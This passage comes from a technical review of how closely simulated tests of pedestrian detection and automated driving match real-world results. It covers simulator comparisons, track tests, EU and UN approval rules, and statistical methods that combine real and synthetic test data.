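Perception is easier to compare in the scenarios that were critical in both simulators. PeVi's detection verdicts differed between the simulators in 83 of the 275 such scenarios that came from PreScan, but in none of the 276 that came from Pro-SiVIC. An agreement rate measured on one set of scenarios therefore cannot be assumed to hold for another. Borg and colleagues could not determine what caused the 83 differences, but they name the sensor models, PeVi's implementation and the way the simulators move the pedestrian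 as possible causes.

The sensor models probably also affected the search. The shortest time to collision, which comes from the simulated sensor, differed by at least 3.5 seconds in 118 of the 400 PreScan scenarios. PeVi's software records four seconds if the sensor never detects the pedestrian or she stays far away, so a single missed reading can produce a difference of this size. The distance to the warning rectangle differed by less than a metre in 88 per cent of the scenarios. Borg and colleagues recommend searching with quantities that depend little on a simulator's sensors and relying mainly on results that recur in several simulators.

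This second recommendation works well for deciding which failures to investigate first. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) adds that verdicts on which two simulators agree should depend less on chance. But discarding every failure on which the simulators disagree would also discard those that only one simulator can produce. According to Borg and colleagues, PreScan concentrates on mechanics and Pro-SiVIC on sensors, so a real sensor problem might appear only in Pro-SiVIC.

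Even when simulators agree, a real test is still needed. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) found that two simulators together predicted the failures of a lane-keeping system better than either did alone, but the failures they predicted occurred in a digital twin, which is itself a simulation.

### Seven test cases for a real car

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, compared simulated runs with runs at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They made a virtual copy of the site's streets from lidar scans and photographs. Baidu's open-source driving software, Apollo, drove both the real car, a Lincoln MKZ, and its simulated counterpart.

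The car turns right at a junction, where a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and then walks on. The tests vary the delay before the pedestrian sets off, the distance walked before hesitating, and the length of the hesitation. A run counts as unsafe if the pedestrian's centre comes within 2.5 metres of the car's centre. Because the car's centre is 2.1 metres from the front bumper but only 0.95 metres from the side, a run can count as unsafe when the pedestrian is beside the car and not close to being hit.

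The researchers simulated 1,294 random combinations, of which 2 per cent were unsafe. From plots of the results they chose seven cases for the track: two unsafe ones, three safe ones close to unsafe ones, and two with only safe cases around them. They left out another group of unsafe cases, which had long starting delays, because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

On the track, a motorised platform pulled a dummy across the road. It could not start automatically at the right moment, so someone started it by hand at the end of a countdown. Eight people needed half a day to set everything up and another half-day for about 25 runs. The published results cover 23:

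| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Safe in simulation | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| Total runs | 6 | 17 | 23 |

The track runs were unsafe 62.5 per cent of the time after a simulated failure, including one collision with the dummy, and safe 93.3 per cent of the time after a simulated pass. If the simulated and track results were unrelated, there would be a less than 1 per cent chance that five or more of the six unsafe runs would follow a simulated failure.

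The percentages are very uncertain. Even if all runs were independent, the 95 per cent intervals would be about 24 to 91 per cent for the share of simulated failures that recur and 0.2 to 32 per cent for the share of simulated passes that turn out unsafe. The runs also repeat only seven cases, and one of the five recurring failures broke the distance limit by just 6 centimetres.

### How the choice of cases changes the result

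Five of the six unsafe track runs belonged to cases that had failed in simulation. It would be wrong to conclude that the simulator finds 83 per cent of the failures on the track, because the researchers deliberately chose many simulated failures. These made up 2 per cent of the simulated cases but 35 per cent of the track runs. If the shares in each row of the table held for all 1,294 cases, and the researchers ran each case once on the track, the simulator would have flagged only

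$$\frac{0.02\cdot\frac{5}{8}}{0.02\cdot\frac{5}{8}+0.98\cdot\frac{1}{15}}\approx 16\%$$

of the unsafe runs. The rest would come from the much larger number of simulated passes.

This figure depends heavily on which simulated passes the researchers tested on the track. Ten of the 15 runs came from cases close to a simulated failure, and these included the only unsafe run. The other five came from the two clearly safe cases. If only a tenth of all simulated passes were close to a failure, and the others were always safe on the track, the simulator would have flagged 56 per cent of the unsafe runs. But five safe runs cannot establish that clearly safe cases never fail, since they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent. In one of these cases, the car stayed 5.45 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 2.79 metres in one track run, 29 centimetres from being judged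 unsafe.

The results support using simulation to choose track tests. Under the two assumptions above, between 2 and 8 per cent of randomly chosen cases would be unsafe on the track, compared with 62.5 per cent of the track runs that repeated a simulated failure. A team that can do only 25 runs a day would find far more problems by starting with the simulated failures. But a simulated pass is much weaker evidence than a simulated failure, especially when the case is close to one that failed.

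### The same failure with different causes

Fremont and colleagues used Apollo's recordings to look for the cause of each unsafe track run. Apollo's planning was at fault in four of the six runs. For example, the car alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and trying to pass. In the fifth, the software wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Perception was at fault only in the collision, where Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second.

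The other unsafe run of the same test case was due to planning, so a failure can recur on the track without the detector making the same mistake. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* also found that similar outputs can depend on different parts of an image. The track table compares only distances, so to confirm a failure of the detector, the researchers would have to check that it missed the pedestrian at the same stage of both the simulated and the real run.

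Some of the disagreement came from how the track tests were run. The hand-operated trigger was imprecise, for example, and the car did not always start from exactly the same place. The researchers therefore took four track runs with accurate position data, copied their actual timing into the simulator and simulated each run five times. The car's real and simulated paths still differed by 5 to 11 units at their worst point, on a measure that counts a metre or a second as one unit. The simulated car turned more sharply, perhaps because the simulator did not properly model a slight slope. Fremont and colleagues conclude that the simulation was not yet accurate enough to provide guarantees about the real car.

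### Replacing one part of the simulation at a time

Few studies can separate these causes. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies and found that only 61 measured more than one of perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

An earlier study from the same group, *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, made a more direct comparison with a small-scale car on indoor tracks. The researchers tested two driving programs around fixed obstacles. The modular program finds obstacles by grouping lidar points and then plans a path, while the end-to-end program is a neural network that turns camera images directly into driving commands. Some runs were fully real and some were fully simulated. Others used a real car with simulated sensor data, or a real car with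 virtual obstacles inserted into its real sensor data. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car leaving its lane.

| Program and track | Fully real | Fully simulated | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, difficult layout | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, difficult layout | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
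| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |

The simulator missed real failures in two rows and produced false ones in the third. On the difficult layout, the end-to-end program failed every time it received simulated images, whether the car was real or simulated, and never failed with real images. The simulated images, rather than the simulated vehicle dynamics, therefore caused these failures.

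The researchers bypassed the modular program's perception and gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The program then completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones, which suggests that late or missing detections had caused the real failures. The simulated car's turning circle was still 45 per cent too tight on left turns, but this did not cause a failure.

These results come from few runs, a small car and a simulator that is not fully photorealistic. The obstacles also stood still, which may explain why vehicle dynamics mattered less than in the comparison of PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. If the car arrives half a second late, a stationary box is still in its path, but a pedestrian running at 5 metres per second has moved 2.5 metres, which can turn a collision into a miss. The practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) similarly judge a simulation by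 its purpose, since one adequate for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception or hardware timing.

### Verdicts that change between identical runs

The verdict of a simulated test can also change when the same scenario is repeated in the same simulator. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin repeatedly ran a driving model on 220 short CARLA routes, some with pedestrians stepping out from between parked cars. The verdict varied between runs in 43.6 per cent of the scenarios. The rule against hitting other vehicles was among those most affected.

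Osikowicz and colleagues cite earlier work that traced differences between CARLA runs to the simulator's game engine, which runs calculations in parallel and does not always finish them in the same order. In another simulator, MetaDrive, the verdict changed in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios. But those tests used a simpler driving program and had no pedestrians, so they do not show that MetaDrive would be equally stable in the CARLA scenarios.

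The driving software can also change a test's verdict from one run to the next. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Apollo, the software in Fremont's car. Apollo's planning module always produces the same output from the same input, but the other modules run in parallel and their messages arrive at slightly different times, so the planner may work with an older position of another road user in one run than in the next. In one of the paper's scenarios, the car avoided a collision in 16 of 20 identical simulations and usually stopped well short of the other vehicle.

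Huai and colleagues removed this variation by reconstructing the planner's inputs from recorded messages and running the planner alone, and they consistently reproduced 658 collision failures. The method could help separate planning faults from perception faults, because the tester can see whether the pedestrian was in the planner's input. It does not show whether a detector that missed the pedestrian in simulation would also miss her on a real road.

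Verdicts that change between runs make the simulator and the track appear to agree less, even if the simulator is perfect. Suppose a scenario ends in a collision in 20 per cent of runs, both in the simulator and on the track. If a tester runs it once in each, a collision in the simulator will be followed by one on the track only 20 per cent of the time. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore treat this instability as separate from the simulation-to-reality gap, though it makes the gap harder to measure.

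Instability also affects which scenarios testers choose. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 scenarios, 20 always fail and the other 980 each fail about once in a hundred runs. Simulating each scenario once would produce about 30 failures, about 10 of them from scenarios that nearly always pass. A tester who took all 30 to the track would see many of the failures disappear and might wrongly attribute this to the renderer. Repeating the 30 in the same simulator first would identify most of the chance failures.

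For the remaining scenarios, the useful comparison is how often each one fails in the simulator and on the track. Twenty repeats of a single scenario take little time in a simulator, but they would take three to five hours on the track at the 10 to 15 minutes per run that Fremont's team needed.

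## What approval rules and standards ask of a simulation

Researchers can decide for themselves how closely simulated runs should match track runs, but a manufacturer of driverless vehicles has to convince an approval authority. In the European Union, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for type-approval of the automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. Type-approval is the official certification of a vehicle model before it goes on sale. The regulation covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and vehicles that park themselves. An emergency brake that assists a human driver, like the one in SMIRK, comes under other rules.

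The regulation details how a manufacturer must document and check a simulation but gives no figure for how closely the simulation must match reality.

### Physical tests remain compulsory

The authority examines the manufacturer's safety concept, which describes the measures that keep the vehicle safe, and the evidence for it. It also conducts or witnesses physical tests. Manufacturers may use simulation as evidence for the safety concept, especially for scenarios that are hard to create on a track or public road, but simulation may not replace the physical tests.

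If the ODD includes pedestrians, the track tests must include one standing in the lane, one crossing it at 5 km/h, one walking along it and one swerving within it. The authority chooses the combinations of vehicle speed, target type and target position. Under the requirements behind these tests, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before any impact.

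A few track tests cannot cover every condition in a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). For the untested conditions, the manufacturer must still demonstrate "to the satisfaction of the type-approval authority" that the vehicle is safely controlled. Rain at dusk or a child behind a van may never occur in a physical test, so the evidence for such cases will often come from simulation. Simulation therefore matters most in cases where the authority has no physical result to compare it with.

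A footnote also gives an indicative overall target of one death per ten million hours of operation, though manufacturers may use another measure. To show with 95 per cent confidence, from real driving alone, that this target is met, a fleet of 100 vehicles would have to run day and night for about 34 years without a death.

### The simulation handbook

A manufacturer that relies on simulation must give the authority a "simulation handbook". Part 4 of the regulation's Annex III sets out the handbook's contents and lists five properties that make a simulation credible: capability (what it can do, and with what risks), accuracy (how well it reproduces the target data), correctness (how sound its data and algorithms are), usability (what training its users need) and fitness for purpose.

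Much of the handbook therefore concerns record-keeping and staff. The manufacturer must store every version of the simulation software that generated data for the approval and trace each result to the settings that produced it. It must also show that the people who validated and used the simulation had the right training.

The technical part starts with the purpose of the simulation, its assumptions and its limits. The manufacturer then considers how severe the harm from a wrong result could be and how much the simulated results influence the driving system. These two factors determine whether a tool needs a full credibility assessment, may need one at the assessor's discretion, or needs none. A rendered test of pedestrian detection would presumably need the full assessment, because a detection failure that doesn't show up in the simulation could kill someone.

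The next step is verification, in which the manufacturer checks that the software correctly implements its own models, looks for inputs that make it behave unrealistically, and varies the parameters to find out which ones affect the results most. Varying the parameters might show that detection at dusk depends heavily on the simulated camera noise. But verification does not compare the simulation with reality, so it cannot show whether that noise is accurate.

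The manufacturer makes that comparison through validation. It chooses the measures, the statistical indicators of agreement, the threshold for those indicators and the scenarios. Possible measures include the detection rate, positions and speeds over time, and the moment braking starts. The manufacturer may validate single models such as the camera, the sensors together with their surroundings, or the whole system. It must show that the indicators meet its threshold and justify why the remaining difference is acceptable for the purpose of the test.

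The manufacturer must also estimate the uncertainty in its input data, its parameters and the structure of its models, and calculate how uncertain this makes the results. One way to examine structure is to compare different modelling approaches, as the two rendering pipelines of SynPeDS would allow. If the results are uncertain, the manufacturer must add "proper safety margins", but the regulation gives no formula for them. Models with random elements must allow exact reruns. The CARLA tests whose verdicts changed between identical runs would probably not have met this condition.

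The hardest requirement is that the validation scenarios be sufficient to ensure that the simulation performs "in the same manner" in scenarios the manufacturer has not compared with reality. The regulation contains no method for showing this. Good results in the validation scenarios may not carry over to others: the generator Pix2pixHD handled label maps from Cityscapes but not those from a simulator.

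The authority must assess all this documentation. It may also carry out physical tests of the complete simulation tool and may later audit the manufacturer. Part 4 does not require it to rerun a simulation or repeat the comparison with reality. An authority could therefore accept the handbook after reviewing only the documents, although it would still see the vehicle itself in the compulsory tests.

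### New rules for parking

In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules. Until then, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type per year in the EU. The amendment adds technical requirements for self-parking vehicles so that manufacturers can eventually sell them in unlimited numbers. It does not change the rules on the credibility of simulations.

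A self-parking vehicle may travel at up to 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with road users in its path. One test uses objects that may be difficult for its sensors, such as those with a uniform surface or weak contrast with the background. This test is a sensible addition, given the effect of weak outlines in Smajić's tests.

The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria, but the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object" for several of the tests. The amendment defines this as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking function can detect and react to. In principle, a manufacturer whose detector misses toddlers could declare a larger child as the smallest object. The duty to avoid all collisions would still apply, and the authority could demand additional scenarios if it noticed the problem.

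### The UN regulation is still pending

The United Nations has prepared similar rules for a larger group of countries. Its World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a Global Technical Regulation and a UN Regulation. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article from the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, countries write the Global Technical Regulation into their own laws, whereas the UN Regulation lets them recognise each other's approvals.

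The UN Regulation is not yet in force, despite the vote in June. The United Nations (2026) notified the contracting parties of the draft on 30 July, under the provisional number 185. The regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

Both documents follow the approach in the UN's guidelines on a New Assessment/Test Method (NATM). According to AUTOCRYPT, this approach requires manufacturers to combine simulation, track tests, tests on public roads and technical assessments, because no single method can demonstrate that a driving system is safe. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the draft UN Regulation requires manufacturers to show that their physical tests are credible, as well as their simulations. This is reasonable, because track tests can also mislead, as the imprecise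 trigger at GoMentum Station showed.

The UN rules also leave much to the judgement of manufacturers and assessors. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which collects reports from the negotiations, cites a co-chair of the drafting group, who said in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass or fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise notes that the draft does not prescribe a single performance figure.

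GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists more detailed draft guidance meant to help manufacturers and authorities interpret the requirements and choose suitable evidence. The draft covers the credibility of simulations but, according to GlobalAutoRegs, creates no new obligations. A manufacturer could therefore depart from it and still comply with the regulation.

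UN rules already give simulation a larger role for ordinary emergency brakes. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2024) records an adopted change to the regulation on emergency braking in light vehicles that permits virtual tests as an alternative to physical ones. Regulators are now discussing general rules for such tests. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a majority at a May 2026 workshop wanted to base these rules on the new driving-system regulation instead of the one for emergency brakes. Another GlobalAutoRegs workshop summary lists credibility levels, uncertainties, safety margins and assessors' qualifications as unresolved. The EU regulation leaves largely the same points open.

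### ISO standards are mostly voluntary

Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) have legal force only when a law gives it to them. ISO 26262 deals with faults, while ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, deals with hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a working detector fails to recognise a woman in a dark coat. Tests with rendered pedestrians mainly concern such failures.

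The EU regulation requires assessors to be competent in ISO 26262 and in ISO/PAS 21448, the earlier edition of ISO 21448. The rules on simulation also borrow from ISO 26262 the idea that a development tool needs closer checks if its errors could cause harm. To show that its simulation staff are competent, a manufacturer must apply the principles of ISO 9001 (a general quality management standard) or something similar.

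Two other standards are relevant to synthetic tests, but the EU rules on simulation mention neither. ISO/PAS 8800:2024 covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including the data used to train and test it. ISO 34502 provides a framework for evaluating automated driving through scenarios. A manufacturer can use them to organise its evidence, but the EU regulation still requires it to justify the difference between its own simulation and reality for the particular tool and purpose.

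### One rendered pedestrian at dusk

Suppose a manufacturer wants approval for a driverless shuttle that travels at 50 km/h. It has no track result for a woman in a dark coat who steps off the kerb at dusk, so it submits a rendered test. The regulation doesn't mention rendered pedestrians, but its general requirements would lead to roughly this evidence:

| Part of the test | Evidence from the manufacturer | Left without a number |
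|---|---|---|
| Camera model | How it set noise, exposure and lens properties from real recordings; which of these affect detection most; how rendered images compare with real ones at dusk | Permitted difference in noise, contrast or sharpness |
| Pedestrian models | Where the figures come from; whether their sizes, clothes and movements represent the people on the route; how they compare with real people | Number and variety of figures |
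| Detector's response | How often and how early the same detector finds people in rendered and real scenes; how uncertain the comparison is | Permitted difference, number of comparisons, size of the safety margin |

The third row matters most, since the camera and the figures may each look right while the detector still reacts differently to the finished image. The manufacturer has to correlate the outcomes of simulated and physical tests, but it could do so by comparing how far from the pedestrian the shuttle stops, without comparing the detector's responses directly. That could miss a difference in the detector's response, since the track tests with Apollo showed that similar outcomes can have different causes.

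Track tests normally use dummies, which must have the characteristics relevant to the vehicle's sensors. If the manufacturer compares its rendered woman only with a dummy, the comparison shows at most that the detector responds to the two alike. The manufacturer would need recordings of real people to show that the result holds for them.

The regulation does contain numbers from which the manufacturer could derive a tolerance. For pedestrians who start to cross, the vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision is above a limit when they enter its lane, provided they were visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. The published limits follow from

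$$\text{TTC} = \frac{v}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $v$ is the vehicle's speed relative to the pedestrian, $\beta$ its maximum deceleration, $\rho$ the time it needs to start braking, and $\tau$ the time until the brakes reach full force. For a vehicle whose passengers wear seat belts, the regulation assumes 6 m/s² for $\beta$, 0.1 seconds for $\rho$ and 0.3 seconds for $\tau$. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, the limit is 1.41 seconds.

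At this limit, the simulated shuttle stops just in time. If the detector recognises the real woman 0.2 seconds later than the rendered one and braking is delayed by the same amount, the real shuttle travels another 2.8 metres before it brakes. It then hits her at about 21 km/h. A 0.2-second difference in detection time is therefore enough for the shuttle to fail the requirement. The manufacturer would have to set a much tighter tolerance or add a safety margin to the simulated result.

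This calculation works only for the timing of a detection. It doesn't show how many rendered and real pedestrians the manufacturer has to compare, or how much the two miss rates may differ. Under the regulation, the manufacturer proposes those figures and the authority accepts or rejects them.

### Who decides what is close enough

Regulators have good reasons not to write one threshold into law. The regulation itself cites the wide differences between driving systems and between simulations. A tolerance that suits a parking function at walking pace could be dangerous at 60 km/h, and an accurate camera model is of little use for testing a lidar. An image's fidelity also depends on the detector, so a fixed limit on pixel differences might exclude useful images and admit misleading ones. Manufacturers could also tune their simulators to meet the threshold without making the images more faithful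 in other respects.

After approval, the regulation also requires manufacturers to report injuries and other safety-related events, and to show every year that the vehicle's performance is consistent with the earlier assessment. This may eventually reveal that the simulation was too optimistic, but the first clear sign of a rare failure to detect pedestrians could be an injury.

The case against this openness is that the manufacturer proposes the measure, the threshold and the scenarios, and knows far more about its simulator than the authority. An assessor who thinks a tolerance is too generous has no published figure to cite. Two authorities could reach different decisions on the same simulation, and under the UN Regulation other countries would recognise the more lenient approval. Outsiders could hardly check that approval, because the detailed analysis behind the safety concept stays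 with the manufacturer and only the authority can inspect it.

Even the authority's freedom to judge is not entirely clear. When it assesses the expertise of the simulation staff, the regulation forbids it to "substitute its judgment" with "that of the manufacturer", which, taken literally, means the authority must form its own view. But the preceding sentence bases the decision on the manufacturer's own demonstration, so the drafters may have meant that the authority must not replace the manufacturer's judgment with its own.

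The argument for flexibility is convincing for the size of the tolerance, but much less so for what the manufacturer must measure. The rules could require every manufacturer to run the same detector on rendered and real pedestrians, and to report separately the people the detector misses only in the real images. They could also require some comparisons to come from places the manufacturer did not use to adjust its simulator. Neither requirement would need a universal threshold. The authority already chooses the parameters for the track tests, but the manufacturer chooses the scenarios that validate its simulation.

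## Estimating a real miss rate from a few real and many synthetic images

Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer proposes how many rendered and real pedestrians to compare. Statistical methods can replace part of that judgment with a calculation. A tester runs the detector on a limited number of paired real and synthetic images, and on many more synthetic images that have no real counterpart. The combined results give an estimate of the real miss rate with a margin of error, without assuming that the detector misses the same share of people in both kinds of image.

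### A hundred thousand renderings without a miss

Suppose a detector finds the pedestrian in each of $N$ independent synthetic scenes. If its true miss rate on such scenes were $p$, the chance of a perfect result would be $(1-p)^N$. This chance falls to 5 per cent when $p$ is about $3/N$, so with 95 per cent confidence the synthetic miss rate is at most about $3/N$, or 0.003 per cent for 100,000 scenes.

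It would be naive to quote this figure for real streets. Imagine that every real scene has a synthetic twin. Whenever the detector misses the real pedestrian, it either misses the twin as well or finds it. The share of scenes in which it misses both cannot exceed the synthetic miss rate, so with the same confidence

$$\text{real miss rate} \le \frac{3}{N} + h$$

where $h$ is the rate of hidden misses, meaning the share of scenes in which the detector misses the real pedestrian but finds the twin. More synthetic scenes shrink $3/N$ and have no effect on $h$. If camera noise hides 2 per cent of real pedestrians and the renderer leaves that noise out, a million perfect renderings lower $3/N$ to 0.0003 per cent, but the detector still misses 2 per cent of real people.

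Only pairs can show how large $h$ is. If 1,000 pairs contain no hidden miss, $h$ is at most 0.3 per cent by the same rule. But if the detector also found every twin, it must have found all 1,000 real pedestrians. Those real images alone bound the real miss rate at 0.3 per cent, so the 100,000 renderings do not improve the estimate. Counting synthetic misses can improve it only if there are some and they tend to occur in the same scenes as the real ones.

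### Correcting for an easy or a hard sample

The method of control variates uses such shared misses. For each of $n$ pairs, let $Y$ be 1 if the detector misses the real pedestrian and 0 if it finds her, and let $S$ be the same for her synthetic twin. The average $\bar Y_n$ is the ordinary estimate of the real miss rate. The tester also calculates the synthetic miss rate on the pairs, $\bar S_n$, and on $N$ further synthetic scenes, $\bar S_N$, and combines the three:

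$$\hat p = \bar Y_n + \lambda\,(\bar S_N - \bar S_n)$$

Suppose the detector misses 20 real pedestrians and 17 twins in 1,000 pairs, and it misses 2.0 per cent of the pedestrians in a very large number of further synthetic scenes. The pairs seem slightly easier than usual, because the synthetic miss rate on them is only 1.7 per cent. With a weight $\lambda$ of 0.7, the tester raises the estimate of the real miss rate from 2.0 to 2.21 per cent.

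The correction uses the synthetic miss rate only as a difference between two synthetic averages. If the renderer made every kind of scene harder by the same amount, both averages would rise equally and the correction would stay the same. If the pairs and the further scenes come from the same population, the difference averages zero over many repetitions, so the correction introduces no bias for any weight chosen beforehand.

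The best weight is the one that gives the smallest variance. For independent scenes, the variance of the estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}-\frac{2\lambda}{n}\operatorname{Cov}(Y,S)+\lambda^2\sigma_S^2\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

where $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_S^2$ are the variances of a single real and a single synthetic outcome. Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives

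$$\lambda^* = \frac{N}{N+n}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,S)}{\sigma_S^2}$$

and inserting this weight gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1-\rho^2\frac{N}{N+n}\right)=\sigma_Y^2\left(\frac{1-\rho^2}{n}+\frac{\rho^2}{N+n}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and synthetic outcomes. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, prove this result in a more general form that allows several synthetic measurements per scene. The expression on the right shows why the number of pairs limits the precision. Further synthetic scenes reduce only $\rho^2/(N+n)$, while $(1-\rho^2)/n$ stays the same until someone records more pairs.

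### What the correlation is worth

This example assumes a real miss rate of 2 per cent, 1,000 pairs and a practically unlimited number of further synthetic scenes. The last column also assumes a synthetic miss rate of 2 per cent.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Standard error (percentage points) | Real images needed for the same precision | Of 20 real misses, twins also missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 1,000 | under 1 |
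| 0.3 | 0.42 | 1,100 | about 6 |
| 0.7 | 0.32 | 1,960 | about 14 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 5,260 | about 18 |

At a correlation of 0.7, the synthetic scenes improve the estimate nearly as much as a second set of 1,000 real images would. The 95 per cent interval narrows from 2 ± 0.87 to 2 ± 0.62 per cent, which could be enough to show that a detector meets a limit of 2.7 per cent. At a correlation of 0.3, the scenes improve the estimate only as much as 100 more real images would.

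A renderer that makes pedestrians too easy to detect also limits the correlation. If the detector misses 2 per cent of real pedestrians but only 0.5 per cent of synthetic ones, $\rho$ cannot exceed 0.5, even if every synthetic miss is also a real one. The synthetic scenes are then worth at most 330 real images. The tester could avoid this limit by recording the detector's confidence in each twin instead of a hit or a miss, since low confidence may indicate a difficult scene even when the detector finds the pedestrian.

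The tester has to measure the correlation for the same outcome they want to estimate. For example, the correlation of 0.7 for persons on redrawn Cityscapes images was calculated from pixel scores, not from whether people were missed.

Luo and colleagues also calculate how to divide a budget between pairs and further synthetic scenes. If a real test costs 100 times as much as a synthetic one, the best split under their formula is about nine further scenes per pair at a correlation of 0.7 and about two at 0.3. Rendering millions of images to go with 1,000 pairs would mostly waste money.

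### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a closely related method for research in which a machine-learning model can predict results that people would otherwise have to measure. In one example, researchers estimate the share of galaxies with spiral arms. A computer-vision model classifies over a million images, and volunteers label a few hundred. The estimate is the model's average prediction minus its average error on the labelled images, which is the control-variate estimate with $\lambda = 1$. In a test on existing labels, 189 labelled galaxies were enough to show that the share exceeds 20 per cent, compared with 449 without the predictions. Showing that part of the Amazon rainforest had disappeared required 21 labelled plots of land instead of 35.

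They also tried treating the predictions as true measurements, and the resulting interval did not contain the correct value in any of the applications. A developer who reports the miss rate on rendered images as the real miss rate makes the same mistake.

In a detector test, the result on the synthetic twin replaces the prediction. If miss rates on real and synthetic images are equal and $N$ is very large, a fixed weight of 1 multiplies the variance of the real-only estimate by $2(1-\rho)$, so it helps only if the correlation $\rho$ is above 0.5. At 0.3, the variance would be 40 per cent larger than without synthetic images. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solves this by estimating the best weight from the data, so that the method largely ignores useless predictions.

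*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the method remains valid even when the predictions are poor, but that they must be independent of the data used to correct them. A tester therefore needs one set of pairs to tune the renderer and another to make the estimate. Otherwise the measured agreement may be too high, as it may be for the filters that Cheng and colleagues chose and scored on the same 90 images.

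### Savings on real roads

Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, tested control variates on real drives. They replayed two seconds of each recording in a neural reconstruction of the scene, then let the driving software continue for eight seconds. They had 138 pairs of real and simulated drives through intersections, plus 781 more simulated drives. For bends, they had 75 pairs and 423 more simulated drives.

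They estimated two averages, the distance to the nearest vehicle and the distance from the centre of the lane. The simulated drives reduced the variance of the estimates by 70 to 83 per cent. For the nearest vehicle at intersections, the 138 pairs gave the same precision as about 807 real drives alone. With this number of simulations, even a perfect correlation could have cut the variance by at most 85 per cent. The correction also lowered the estimated average distance from 10.6 to 9.6 (apparently metres), because other vehicles were closer in the further simulations than in the simulated halves of the pairs.

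These savings do not extend to pedestrian detection. The correlation was above 0.9, and 0.995 for the distance at intersections, probably in large part because both versions of a drive start with the same vehicles in the same places. A car that starts far away usually stays far away, even if the detector works better in one version than in the other. Missed pedestrians are much rarer, and whether the detector misses one depends on details such as the contrast between a coat and the wall behind it.

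An experiment with nuPlan, a driving simulation benchmark, is closer to the problem of rare failures. Luo and colleagues used simulations in which other road users follow a fixed path to estimate the results of reactive simulations, which take more computation. For the share of intersection scenes with less than a second to a collision, the correlation between the two was only about 0.43. With their 565 pairs and 1,320 further fixed-path simulations, the formula gives a variance reduction of 13 per cent, equivalent to increasing the number of reactive simulations by about 15 per cent. Both types of result are simulated, so the experiment does not show what correlation to expect between a simulator and a real road.

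To raise a low correlation, Luo and colleagues train a small neural network to predict the real result from several simulated measurements and a description of the scene. This helps only if the higher correlation reduces the number of pairs needed by more than the number used for training. In a test with a four-legged robot, the correlation between real and simulated tracking errors was 0.07, and a network trained on 50 of the 200 pairs raised it to 0.62. The estimate then needed 145 pairs to match the precision of 200 real tests, or 195 including the training pairs, which is only five fewer. They report that matching the improved estimate would have taken 38 per cent more real tests, but they appear to leave out the training pairs, and their published variances imply about 6 per cent.

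*Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) reduces this loss by training several models on different parts of the labelled data and correcting each with the part it was not trained on. Every pair then contributes to the estimate.

### Sixty trials with a robot arm

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. They made 3D models of about 120 real objects and tested the arm's control program on each object in reality and in simulation, scoring how much of the task the robot completed between 0 and 1. They then repeatedly drew 60 pairs of real and simulated results and added simulations with other objects.

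| Control program | Real score | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one object | 0.25 | 0.70 | over 25% |
| Trained on seven objects, four starting positions | 0.83 | 0.59 | over 20% |
| Trained on seven objects, three easier positions | 0.98 | −0.05 | none |
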